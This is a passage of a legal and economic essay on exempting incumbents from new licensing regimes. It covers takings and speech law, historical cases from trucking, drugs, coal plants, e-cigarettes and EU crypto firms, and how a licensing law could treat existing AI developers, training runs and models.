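Even so, older cases suggest that ending an existing use is often lawful. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the owner of a brewery built before the state banned alcohol said the ban had reduced its value from $10,000 to $2,500. The Court denied compensation because the state was preventing what it considered a harmful use and had not taken the building for itself.

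In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a retroactive law that required coal mine operators to pay benefits to miners with black lung disease who had left the industry before it was passed. The Court held that a law is not invalid merely because it upsets settled expectations, as long as Congress acted rationally, and that it was rational to charge the companies that had profited from the miners' work. Under this test, a licensing law can usually impose new duties on an incumbent based on its earlier conduct.

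*Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) suggests a limit. Congress had charged a company for the health care of retired miners, although it had stopped employing miners in the 1960s and had not signed the later agreements that promised lifetime benefits. Five justices found this unconstitutional. Four of them called it a taking, while Justice Kennedy rejected that theory and relied on due process, so no single reason had a majority. An incumbent can use the case against a large bill for conduct long past, but it helps little against a requirement to get a license before continuing to operate.

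*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) concerned test data that Monsanto had given the government to get its pesticides approved. The Court held that the data could be property, and that whether the government had taken it depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted it. From 1972 to 1978, the statute promised confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing or using data from those years in breach of that promise could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the terms in 1978, because it knew the new terms and chose to apply. A licensing agency can therefore demand secrets from incumbents, but it should be careful about changing the terms for secrets it already holds.

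### Compelled waivers

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government often cannot require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could refuse altogether. Broadcasters could already invoke this doctrine, since the Supreme Court had applied it in *Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926) to strike down a California law that made a private trucking business accept the duties of a public carrier before it could use the highways.

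The radio waiver survived because the courts thought broadcasters had given up very little. The District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that the waiver added nothing to the government's power and did not imply that broadcasters would otherwise have had a right to their wavelengths, but the Seventh Circuit treated accepting a license as a real surrender. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since a station with no right had nothing to surrender. The Supreme Court did not mention the waiver in *Nelson Brothers*. None of the three courts had to decide whether Congress could use a waiver to remove a property right that would otherwise have required compensation.

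Later cases make that harder. The Court now requires any demand for property in exchange for a building permit to be closely connected and roughly proportional to the project's effects. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of a grower's crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that pesticides, unlike raisins, are dangerous. A radio-style waiver is therefore safest when it covers only a claim to a public resource. A waiver of every possible objection to the law would be much more vulnerable, and the utilities' resistance after 1935 suggests that a regulator may not need one.

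### The utilities that refused to register

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of August 1935 threatened its incumbents far more than the Radio Act did. Holding companies controlled much of the country's gas and electricity through layers of subsidiaries. The Act required them to register with the SEC and let the agency break up systems that were too complicated or geographically scattered. Pritchard and Thompson, in *Securities Law and the New Deal Justices*, quote a judgment that the government had never taken such total control of an industry except in wartime.

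After December 1, 1935, an unregistered holding company could not lawfully use the mails or interstate commerce for most of its business. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Achieving Success Through Delay*, 57 smaller utilities registered, while more than a hundred companies sued in thirteen federal courts. The government could hardly enforce a filing requirement by cutting off much of the country's electricity, and the Supreme Court had recently struck down several New Deal laws.

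The government responded by picking one case and suspending most enforcement until it was over. On November 26, 1935, the SEC sued the Electric Bond and Share Company, whose system operated in 32 states, and asked only that it register. The U.S. Supreme Court described the other measures in *Landis v. North American Co.* (1936):

- The Attorney General and the SEC promised not to seek criminal penalties until the Supreme Court had ruled, or to seek them afterwards for earlier violations.
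- The Postmaster General promised not to exclude companies from the mails in the meantime.
- The SEC let a company reserve its constitutional rights when it registered, and declare its registration void if a court found the reservation ineffective.
- The government asked courts to pause the other suits and offered to accept a temporary injunction against enforcing the Act.

A trial judge in Washington had paused two of the suits until the Supreme Court decided the test case. In *Landis*, the Court agreed that judges can make one suit wait for another, but found this delay too long. It said the pause could last only until the trial court ruled in the test case. This limit did the government little harm, because the trial judge in that case, Julian Mack, ruled for the SEC in January 1937.

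Mack upheld the registration requirement without ruling on the rest of the Act, so a company could register and still fight a breakup order later. According to TIME's *Registration Without Surrender*, two of the largest holdouts, with combined assets of more than $1.3 billion, soon told their stockholders that they would drop their suits and register. They also had a financial reason to do so, because interest rates were low and registration would let them raise money in the securities markets. More companies followed in February 1938. TIME's *The Government's Week* (1938) reported that three had come forward within about two weeks, although the Supreme Court had still not ruled.

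On March 28, 1938, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act's registration requirement by six votes to one in *Electric Bond & Share Co. v. Securities and Exchange Comm'n*. It held that Congress could demand information from companies engaged in interstate commerce and could bar those that refused from the mails and that commerce. The companies argued that registration was only a way to bring them under the rest of the Act. The Court answered that disclosure was useful in itself, and that a clause in the Act preserved its remaining provisions if a court struck down others. It declined to rule on the breakup provisions because nobody had yet tried to apply them to these companies.

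According to the SEC (1938), several large companies registered the same day, and nearly all the others did so as soon as they could complete the forms. The Court did not uphold the SEC's power to simplify corporate structures until 1946, in *American Power & Light Co. v. SEC*, a challenge by two companies from the Bond and Share system.

Suspending enforcement preserved the regime but gave the holdouts a delay of almost 28 months. In *The Simplification of Holding Company Systems*, Burns (1938) told the American Bar Association that most of the largest and most complicated systems had avoided SEC control in this period, so the agency had developed fewer precedents than it otherwise would have. Burns said the SEC had brought the test case to speed up a ruling, but the SEC Historical Society says the government deliberately delayed until the Supreme Court's membership had changed. Two conservative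 justices did retire before the decision. Given the margin of the decision, the delay may have been unnecessary by 1938, but nobody could have known that in 1935.

### Money already spent on training

An AI developer might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run before a law required a license to deploy the model. If the agency refused the license, the developer's best argument would be that it had spent the money lawfully and that a model it could neither sell nor use was worthless. It could also argue that the radio cases do not apply, because it had used its own or rented computers, occupied no public channel, and created the model itself. Under the Seventh Circuit's distinction, the model would look more like the coal land than permission to use the air.

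The government's best argument is that refusing to license a dangerous use of property does not take the property. The developer would keep the model, its data and its computers, and could often add safeguards and apply again. Courts applying *Penn Central* look at the effect on the property as a whole, so they might weigh the loss of one model against the developer's whole business. The Supreme Court also remarked in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*, a 1992 case about beachfront land, that owners of personal property used in commerce should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. The government would probably win unless it seized the model for its own use or refused the license for reasons that had little to do with danger.

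The developer's expectations would also matter. Smith notes that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing advanced models in 2023, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended a licensing agency to the Senate that May. The government could say that anyone who began training after that knew a license might be required. Developers could fairly reply that Congress enacts few of senators' proposals and that a firm cannot plan around all of them. No court has decided how much warning such proposals give.

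No court has said whether the Constitution would protect a training run that is half finished when a licensing requirement takes effect. In many states, a builder with a valid permit who has done substantial work can finish under the old zoning rules. An AI developer that needed no permit when it started training would have acted just as lawfully, but it would have no official approval to point to. Congress gave half-built radio stations no such protection in 1927.

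Retroactivity is a weaker objection to a deployment license, because the license governs what the developer does next. The objection is stronger if the license depends on training records that nobody was required to keep. Under *Turner Elkhorn*, the government would need a rational reason for that condition, and an agency could avoid most of the difficulty by accepting tests of the finished model instead. Punishing a developer for training without a license before the law existed would be much riskier. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, and courts do not read a civil statute as retroactive unless Congress clearly says so.

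### Model weights and inspections

Model weights are valuable largely because competitors do not have them, so a developer has a strong argument that they are trade secrets and therefore property. Under *Monsanto*, an agency could probably still require access to the weights as a condition of a license, if it said in advance how it would use them. Testing a model in private takes much less from the developer than publishing its weights or giving them to a rival.

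The developer would rely on *Horne* to argue that selling software is an ordinary business, not a favor from the government. The government would answer that a model able to help someone build a weapon is more like a pesticide than a raisin. No court has chosen between these comparisons, and the choice may depend on the evidence about the particular model. Courts also haven't decided whether the government would owe compensation if hackers stole weights that a developer had been required to give an agency. The agency could avoid that question by testing models on the developer's own computers.

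Incumbents have their strongest claim over information they gave the government before the law was passed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, may hold information that developers gave it voluntarily under a promise of confidentiality. If a later statute let the government publish that information, the developers would be in much the same position as Monsanto was with the data it submitted from 1972 to 1978.

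Inspections should be easier to defend. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organizers regular access to their land, but said that the government could generally make a license conditional on reasonable health and safety inspections. Inspections must still comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. The Court has let inspectors enter without a warrant in only a few closely regulated industries, such as liquor and firearms, and it has not considered whether AI is one of them. A statute could reduce the risk of a successful challenge by letting a developer ask a judge to review an inspection demand before complying.

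### Whether a license for a model restrains speech

In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected broadcasters' First Amendment challenge, holding that nobody had a free-speech right to use radio without a license. The Court reasoned that radio differed from other means of expression because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. This reasoning does not apply to AI, because one company's model does not prevent another's from working.

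Because computer code can be speech, a developer could argue that requiring a license for an AI model is a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which courts rarely allow. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel found that export licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's opinion, but it never issued a ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were valid. Users could also argue that they have a right to receive the information a model produces.

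The government's strongest reply is that it would be licensing a model's capabilities, regardless of the opinions the model expresses. A rule against releasing a system that can break into hospital computers resembles other safety rules, even though the system's output is text. Courts generally accept incidental limits on speech if they serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and go no further than necessary. In May 2025, in an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

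Whether the First Amendment protects incumbents from licensing may depend on the activity the license covers. Running a training job in a data center looks least like speech. Offering a model to customers is harder to classify, because the same service can write a political essay or carry out a cyberattack. Publishing weights for anyone to download is closest to what the mathematician in *Bernstein* wanted to do, although people can't read weights the way they read source code. No appellate court has decided the question for any of these activities.

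Courts accepted "public interest, convenience, or necessity" as a definite enough standard for radio licenses. Outside broadcasting, they strike down licensing schemes that let officials approve or refuse speech at their own discretion, and they require a prompt decision and quick judicial review. A license for AI models would be much more likely to survive a challenge if it relied on published technical tests, set a short deadline for decisions and gave officials no authority to consider political opinions in a model's output.

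The speech objection is also the one most likely to disrupt a transition. A developer with a plausible speech claim can ask a judge to block enforcement at the outset, whereas one that wins a takings claim normally gets money, often years later, and the license requirement stays in force. The utilities gained a 28-month delay, but their main business changed slowly. In AI, a delay that long would cover several generations of frontier models.

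## What exemptions for incumbents do over time

Courts will rarely stop Congress from closing an incumbent's business, so whether to exempt incumbents is mostly a policy question. Legal scholars and economists have argued about it since the 1970s. They disagree about how often an exemption makes sense, but they largely agree that open-ended exemptions do harm, and the experience of six industries mostly supports that view.

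### Why legislatures exempt incumbents

Many people think it unfair to change the rules for owners who built their plants under the old ones. According to Hsu (2006), this was one reason Congress exempted existing facilities in 1977, when it tightened pollution rules for new ones. Supporters of the exemption also argued that a sudden change would discourage investment, and that putting pollution controls into a new plant was much more efficient than adding them to an old one.

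Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, points out that the fairness argument for exempting incumbents is circular. Owners know that laws change, and they can reasonably expect an exemption only if governments usually grant one, so their expectations cannot settle whether governments should.

The argument about refitting costs is better. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, imagines a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, when the law required that type. A cheaper and better scrubber then comes on the market. Anyone building a new factory should obviously install it. The existing factory, however, would have to pay the full price of the new scrubber and the cost of removing the old one, and would gain only the difference in pollution between the two. In a simplified form of Shavell's model, the regulator should exempt the incumbent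 if

(p₁ − p₂) × h < c + t

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of an accident with the old and new devices, h is the harm an accident would do, c is the price of the new device and t is the cost of switching. In one of Shavell's examples, the new device would reduce expected harm by $27,000. It costs $22,000, and switching costs another $8,000 because the factory has to stop production. The total of $30,000 is more than the benefit, so the factory should keep its old device. But if the owner is closing the factory for renovation anyway, switching might cost only $1,000, and the exemption should end.

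This reasoning applies only to precautions that last. A firm that inspects its tanks for leaks once a week can switch to three times a week as easily as a newcomer can, so it has no claim to an exemption from a stricter inspection rule. Shavell counts trained staff and established reporting systems as partly durable, so incumbents may deserve some time to change these. But much of what a license requires, such as admitting inspectors and answering their questions, doesn't force a firm to scrap earlier investments. The case for an exemption is also weaker for assets that firms replace quickly, such as AI models.

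Exemptions can also make a law easier to pass. Kaplow gives the example of taxi owners who paid a lot for their licenses and may fight deregulation unless someone compensates them. He sees two problems with buying off opponents. The politically influential will get relief whether the reform is good or bad, and firms will lobby harder for privileges if they expect compensation for losing them. These are good objections to routinely granting exemptions, but they are less persuasive when the realistic alternative is no licensing law at all. Even then, legislators should try to keep the exemptions as narrow as possible.

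### A worked example

Suppose an old plant costs 50 a year to run, and refitting it to meet a new standard would add 15 a year. A new plant costs 45 a year, including construction, plus 10 a year to comply.

| Law | Old plant | New plant | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new standard | 50 | 45 | Replaces the old plant |
| Same standard for everyone | 65 | 55 | Replaces the old plant |
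| Old plant exempt | 50 | 55 | Keeps the old plant |

The exemption leads the owner to keep a plant it would have replaced if Congress had done nothing. If the old plant pollutes more than an unregulated new one would, the law increases pollution for as long as the old plant lasts.

The exemption saves only 5 a year, so it is worth having only if the extra harm from the old plant, compared with a new plant that complies, is less than 5 a year. A regulator who looked only at the cost of refitting would put the saving at 15.

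The exemption can also make an unprofitable old plant profitable. Suppose that competition between new plants sets the market price. Before the law that price would be 45, and the old plant would lose 5 a year. Afterwards the price would be 55, and the old plant would make 5 a year. A newcomer with a better plant cannot win customers by charging less, because the incumbent can sell at 54 and still make a profit. Kaplow makes the same point about product bans that apply only to new manufacturers, which can leave existing manufacturers better off than no ban would.

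Anyone who builds before a future cutoff will save the compliance cost of 10 a year, perhaps for decades. Shavell concludes that exemptions are desirable less often once one accounts for firms that enter early to qualify. *Allocation and Uncertainty* (Nash 2009) examines a similar problem with rights that a government allocates to existing users. The users may behave wastefully to secure more of these rights, and if the government tries to prevent this, they may start to anticipate its measures too. Even a backdated cutoff, like the one in the 1934 Act, works only if firms do not guess the date.

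An end date would limit the damage. If the exemption lasted five years, the owner would keep the old plant for five years and then replace it, because the owner would be comparing 65 with 55. But this works only if the owner believes the exemption will end on time, and Congress's 1936 decision to let unlisted stock trading continue shows why an owner might not.

### Where the scholars disagree

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like other uncertainty, and that markets usually handle it better than government relief does. His later article uses the example of floods. People who expect the government to pay for flood damage will build too much on flood plains, and firms that expect an exemption will likewise invest too much in things that a later law might restrict. Owners who want protection can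 buy insurance or spread their investments. Kaplow has since said that his 1986 article sometimes overstated its case, and he presents the later one as a framework, not a recommendation against all relief.

Shavell replies that this criticism holds for taxes and for rules that make firms pay for whatever harm they do, but not for safety standards. A sensible regulator would exempt a firm from a new standard only when complying would cost more than it was worth, so the exemption would not hinder a desirable reform. Expecting an exemption would not distort the firm's earlier choices either, because the old standard had already dictated them.

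The second part of this reply is weak for a new licensing regime, because there was often no old standard and incumbents chose their own precautions. Shavell thinks exempting such firms can still be right, and the arithmetic about refitting costs supports that. But a firm that sees a law coming and expects an exemption has little reason to build to the standard it foresees, which was Kaplow's worry. The first part assumes a well-informed regulator. Shavell concedes that an agency may know only the average cost of switching, and will then exempt some firms that could switch cheaply and burden others that cannot.

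Shavell and Kaplow also disagree about insurance. *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (Shavell 2014) argues that governments should soften legal changes because firms mostly cannot insure against them, since a new law causes losses for everyone at once. Kaplow's best answer is that large companies with many shareholders hardly need insurance. That seems right for most big incumbents, but not for a family trucking business.

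Nash and Revesz (2007) argue in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* that an exemption gives owners a reason to keep old plants running longer than they would with no regulation at all, especially if they can modernize without meeting the new standard. They also argue that fairness does not justify an exemption without significant limits. Shavell largely agrees about power plants, arguing that as old plants become more expensive to maintain and pollution controls improve, an exemption that made sense at first will eventually stop making sense.

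Kaplow's ranking of the methods of relief is useful to a legislature that has already decided to give it. Paying firms for their losses does the least damage afterwards, because the harmful activity still stops. Exempting existing assets is worse, and delaying the law for everyone is worse still, because newcomers can also use the delay. Kaplow would often prefer a slightly weaker rule at once to a full rule later, because the last increments of a rule usually add little. For example, if a rule of strictness s, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces a share 2s − s² of the greatest possible net benefit, a rule at 90 percent strictness produces 99 percent of it. A delay that gave incumbents similar relief would lose roughly 10 percent.

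### Trucking after 1935

Congress put interstate trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the railroad regulator, in the Motor Carrier Act of August 1935. A new carrier had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service. Common carriers, which served the general public, were exempt from this requirement if they had been in genuine operation on June 1, 1935, about ten weeks before the Act became law, and applied by February 12, 1936. They could keep operating until the ICC decided on their applications.

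In *Grove v. United States* (Counsel Stack), the court explained why the ICC needed a filing deadline. Without one, the ICC would have had to guess how many carriers already existed when it decided whether the public needed another. It might have licensed a newcomer and then received a late claim from an incumbent on the same route.

The ICC received more than 80,000 applications. Carriers had to document what they had hauled and where, often from poor records, and the ICC generally limited their certificates to the service they could prove. A contested case could take years. In *Gregg Cartage & Storage Co. v. United States* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ICC's refusal of an application that Gregg, an Ohio trucking company, had filed more than six years earlier. The Act required carriers to have operated continuously from June 1935 until the ICC's hearing, apart from interruptions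 beyond their control, and the Court agreed that Gregg's bankruptcy was not such an interruption.

Carriers that qualified got certificates with no end date, which they could sell with the ICC's approval. Newcomers still had to prove a public need, usually over the objections of carriers already on the route. In the year to June 1966, motor carrier applications made up 6,767 of the 8,886 formal proceedings that the ICC closed. Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported in 1978 that critics thought the entry controls protected existing carriers from competition. Carriers also set rates together under an antitrust exemption.

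Congress relaxed the controls in 1980, and the number of trucking companies doubled in the next ten years, according to the encyclopedia entry *Motor Carrier Act (1935)*. Accounting rules soon made carriers write off what they had paid for certificates, since almost anyone could now get one. This suggests that the controls had kept out many competitors. But the controls probably did more harm than the exemption, because a certificate from 1935 would have been worth little if the ICC had licensed every competent applicant.

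### Drugs approved before 1962

From 1938, American drug manufacturers had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In October 1962 Congress also required them to show that it worked. By then the FDA had approved several thousand products on evidence of safety alone. Congress gave their makers two years before the agency could withdraw an approval for lack of evidence that the drug worked.

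The FDA had far too few staff to review all the drugs. In 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences for help, and 30 panels of experts reviewed about 16,000 claims about what the drugs could do. The panels finished in about three years. Acting on their findings took much longer, because the FDA had to proceed product by product and manufacturers could ask for hearings. Public health groups sued over the delay, and in 1972 a federal court gave the agency four more years to finish. In 1973 the Supreme Court let the FDA refuse a hearing to any manufacturer without a well-controlled study.

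By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, and 167 were still pending. So almost a third of the products did not do what their makers claimed, and patients had gone on buying some of these for up to two decades after the law. The two-year grace period made little difference, because even after it ended, a drug stayed on sale until the FDA acted against it.

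But few of these manufacturers gained a permanent advantage. They eventually had to meet the same standard as newcomers, and those that could not meet it had to stop selling the product.

Some even older drugs had never gone through the approval system. One was colchicine, a gout remedy that several companies sold for about ten cents a pill. In 2009 the FDA approved one company's version and gave it a period of exclusive rights, and in 2010 it ordered the others off the market. The price rose to nearly $5 a pill. A regulator that ends an exemption therefore has to consider how many incumbents will qualify for approval, especially if the law rewards the first to apply.

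### Coal plants under the Clean Air Act

In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit pollution from new plants, and in 1977 it added a much stricter permitting program, New Source Review. A large new coal boiler had to remove up to 90 percent of its sulfur dioxide, which in practice required a scrubber. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites an EPA estimate that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million to install. Existing boilers were exempt indefinitely unless their owners made a major modification.

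Congress expected the exemption for existing coal boilers to end on its own, because people thought a boiler lasted about 30 years. But more than 40 percent of the coal boilers operating in 1977 were still in use in 2018. Between 2002 and 2014, permits for new coal boilers took an average of 496 days. Exempt boilers needed no permit, so only those building new ones faced this delay.

Old boilers might have lasted this long without the exemption, so exempt boilers need to be compared with similar ones that had to comply. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) does this, using new data on state pollution rules to separate the effect of the federal exemption from that of other regulation. It finds that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which implies a drop from about 4 percent to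 1.6 percent. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year.

The cost to the public is much less certain. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues put the harm from the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, but their 2022 draft estimated $65 billion for 1998 alone. Both versions found that exempt boilers retired later and ran more. The draft also found a smaller effect where states had their own strict sulfur rules, which suggests that later rules covering both old and new plants can undo part of an exemption.

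Owners could lose the exemption by improving a plant too much. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) tested whether this discouraged investment. When the EPA enforced the rule more strictly, owners of plants at risk of losing the exemption spent less on capital, but the paper found no discernible effect on emissions or other inputs. An earlier draft, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, also found suggestive evidence that plants lasted longer where environmental rules were strictest.

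*Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) reports a different result for emissions. In 1999 the EPA sued the owners of 46 plants for modifying them without meeting the standards for new plants. Just before the lawsuits, emissions fell by about 10 percent at plants that were much more likely to be targets. The two studies measured the threat of enforcement differently, which may explain the different results. Neither study supports the fear that strict enforcement made old plants dirtier.

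From 2002 the Bush administration let owners make more changes without losing the exemption, arguing that owners would modernize and pollute less. Nash and Revesz accept that some owners would make improvements they had been avoiding, but argue that others would put off changes they would otherwise have made. Shavell criticizes the older test as well, because in important contexts an owner lost the exemption only if a modification increased pollution. A plant that has shut down for major work can often install new controls cheaply, so this is a good time to require them even if the work adds no pollution.

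### Workers in newly licensed occupations

When a state begins to license an occupation, it usually exempts people already working in it from the new requirements. Han and Kleiner, in *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering on Labor Market Outcomes*, studied how pay and employment changed with the number of years since licensing began. They covered 15 occupations that every state licenses, over 75 years.

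Wages rose with the age of the licensing law, both for exempt workers and for those who continued in the occupation. Han and Kleiner estimate that licensing raised the wages of exempt workers by almost 5 percent. These workers benefited from restricted entry without paying for the extra training. People in the licensed occupations also worked longer hours, though labor force participation was moderately lower. Results varied a lot between occupations, so the 5 percent estimate is a poor guide to any single occupation.

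Part of the gain might come from customers' greater trust in a licensed occupation, which would be a benefit of the law and not just a transfer from newcomers. Either way, the gain is modest compared with what trucking certificates or coal boilers brought their owners. This exemption also ends as workers retire, whereas a boiler's owner can keep an exempt boiler running by replacing parts.

### E-cigarettes waiting for a decision

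A 2009 law required FDA authorization for any tobacco product that was not on the American market on February 15, 2007. Cigarette brands sold on that date were permanently exempt, so the most dangerous products were the easiest to keep selling. The law did not automatically cover e-cigarettes, but the FDA extended it to them in a rule published in May 2016.

Almost every e-cigarette was too new for the 2007 exemption. The FDA therefore let products on sale by August 8, 2016, stay on the market while their makers prepared applications. It published the rule three months before this cutoff, which gave manufacturers time to bring out new products. The FDA first set an application deadline of August 2018 and planned to allow a further year for its review. In 2017 it moved the deadline to August 2022 and dropped the one-year limit.

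The share of high school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month then rose from 11.7 percent in 2017 to 27.5 percent in 2019, according to the government's annual survey. Much of the increase came from Juul, which had gone on sale in 2015 and so benefited from the grace period. Health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge held that the FDA had no power to suspend the law for so long. After a delay for the pandemic, applications were due on September 9, 2020, and products could stay on sale for up to a year while the FDA reviewed them.

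Companies applied for more than 6.5 million products. The FDA acted on over 90 percent of them within a year, mostly by rejecting them in bulk. It refused to consider about 4.5 million products from one company because the applications were incomplete, and it denied hundreds of thousands of flavored products for lack of evidence that they helped adult smokers more than they attracted children. The FDA had planned to give priority to the best-selling brands, but their applications were the most detailed. Small companies were therefore among the first to receive denials, while several of the biggest brands stayed on sale past the one-year limit without a decision. The FDA rejected Juul in June 2022, suspended that decision within weeks, and authorized the brand in July 2025.

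By then the FDA had authorized 39 e-cigarette products, nearly all from a few large companies. Small manufacturers lost out, much as small radio stations had in 1928. But shops also sold great quantities of unauthorized disposable e-cigarettes, most of them from China, and being one of a few legal sellers is worth much less if the regulator cannot stop illegal sales.

### Crypto firms in the European Union

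The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires companies that exchange, hold or manage crypto-assets for customers to have a license. The requirement took effect on December 30, 2024. A firm already operating lawfully under national rules could continue without a license until a regulator granted or refused its application, or until July 1, 2026 at the latest. Member states could shorten this period or refuse to offer it. The Netherlands allowed six months, Germany twelve, and France the full eighteen.

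Firms also had a reason to apply early. The new license lets a company serve customers throughout the EU, while a firm relying on the transition could continue only under the national rules that had allowed it to operate. Few other transitions have rewarded incumbents for complying early.

The main weakness was that national regulators issued licenses valid throughout the EU, so firms could look for the fastest regulator. In July 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates these regulators, published a review concluding that Malta should have resolved some important issues before licensing one crypto company. A fixed deadline may have encouraged such haste, though competition between countries for crypto business would probably have done so anyway.

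In January 2026, France's market regulator said that about 90 registered firms still had no license and that some 40 percent of these did not intend to apply. The transition ended on schedule in July. It is too soon to tell whether early applicants will keep an advantage, but the Regulation does not let them keep the old national standards.

### What separates the six cases

| Case | End date for incumbents | Could the regulator keep up? | Lasting advantage for incumbents |
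|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking | None for carriers that qualified | Not in contested cases, which could take years | Large, until Congress relaxed entry in 1980 |
| Older drugs | Two years, but drugs stayed on sale until the FDA acted | No; 167 products were still pending after 22 years | Small; almost a third of products failed the review |
| Coal boilers | None | Incumbents needed no permit; newcomers waited 496 days on average | Large, and still measurable decades later |
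| Licensed workers | Usually none, apart from retirement | Little to review | Wages almost 5 percent higher |
| E-cigarettes | Several, which the FDA or a court moved | Only by rejecting most products in bulk | Moderate; illegal products took much of the market |
| EU crypto firms | July 1, 2026, or earlier | Varied between countries | Too early to tell |

Truckers, boiler owners and existing workers never had to meet the standard that newcomers faced, and their advantage lasted for decades. Drug and e-cigarette makers could stay on the market only while the FDA applied that standard to them, and their advantage lasted about as long as the FDA's backlog of reviews. Whether incumbents eventually had to meet the standard seems to matter more than whether the law had an end date, although six cases from such different industries cannot prove it.

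The two-year limit for older drugs failed because no drug came off the market automatically when it expired. Crypto firms without a license, by contrast, had to stop operating on July 1, 2026, even if the regulator had not finished reviewing their applications. Such a rule could close a good firm because its regulator was slow, so it is fair only if the regulator can meet the deadline.

Agencies usually can't meet a deadline for deciding applications if every incumbent applies at once and each application needs close study. The ICC, the FDA in the 1960s and the FDA again in 2020 all ran into this problem. The SEC avoided it in 1935 by giving companies' filings only a quick check at first. Delay also hurts newcomers more than incumbents in the same queue, because incumbents earn money while they wait and newcomers that need a license to start do not.

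## What counts as an existing operation at an AI developer

How long an exemption lasts depends on what it covers. A law on AI could exempt a company, a data center, a training run or a model, and some of these last much longer than others.

### Six things a license could cover

Smith's three stages were the data center, training and deployment. A government could also license the whole company, the finished model, or the developer's own use of an unreleased model.

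| What the license covers | What exists on the first day | How a regulator would know |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Firms that have trained a frontier model or are training one | Corporate records, revenue, a required filing |
| The data center | Buildings, chips and power connections | Building permits, electricity contracts, site visits |
| The training run | Runs in progress, and perhaps runs with computers already reserved | Computing bills, logs, notices filed before a run |
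| The finished model | Stored weights, released or not | A digital fingerprint of the weights, filed by the cutoff |
| Internal use | Staff and automated systems working with unreleased models | Mostly the company's own logs and reports, plus whistleblowers |
| Public release | Chatbots, programming interfaces, published weights | Anyone can see them, though not which model is running |

An exemption for a company is the broadest kind, because it covers whatever the company does next. An exempt developer could train a model a hundred times larger than any it had at the cutoff. It could also sell itself to a firm without an exemption, much as truckers sold their certificates. A law could forbid the sale, but the exemption would still cover the developer's own growth.

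An exempt data center would resemble an exempt coal boiler, since the owner could replace the chips every few years and keep the building. The exemption might also benefit the data center's owner instead of the AI developer, because many developers rent their computers.

A developer could exploit an exemption for existing training runs by starting a small run just before the cutoff and enlarging it later. A law could prevent this by exempting only the computation that the developer had planned and recorded in advance. The European Union's AI Act already leads developers to make such records. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate a run's total computation before they start, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross a threshold.

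A finished model is easy to identify, but developers often train released models further. A regulator could detect any change from the model's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file of weights, because changing even one weight changes the code. The regulator could not tell from the fingerprint whether the change mattered. If any change ended a model's exemption, the exemption might be gone within weeks, but if no change did, a developer could keep improving an exempt model indefinitely.

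Internal use is the hardest activity to observe and probably the easiest to expand. Fifty engineers might be trying out a model at the cutoff, and a year later it might be running thousands of automated research jobs without anyone outside knowing. A developer could also bring in outsiders as testers. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier models, does not count giving a model to a third party as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

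A public release is easy to find, but a developer can change the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name. The developer can also give an old model new tools or sell it to many more customers. A license required only for release would not cover a dangerous model that the developer kept for itself.

A company license gives a regulator the most leverage, because it covers unreleased models and remains in force when the products change. An exemption from it would also do the most harm. But a legislature can license one thing and exempt another. It could require every company to have a license from the first day and give extra time only to particular models.

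### Why an exemption for a model fades

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months and keeps each one on sale for eighteen. On the cutoff date it is selling three models, all exempt. Six months later two of the three models on sale are exempt, after a year only one is, and after eighteen months none are. If the law had exempted the company instead, every model it sold would be exempt for as long as the company existed.

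A regulator gives up fairly little by exempting models already on sale. The exemption protects customers from losing a service overnight, and competition from better models gives the developer a reason to retire the exempt ones. If licenses for new models took years to get, though, the exempt models would stay on sale longer.

The exemption also loses its effect over time only if it does not cover a model's successors, so the law has to define when a changed model counts as a new one.

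### The European transition rule

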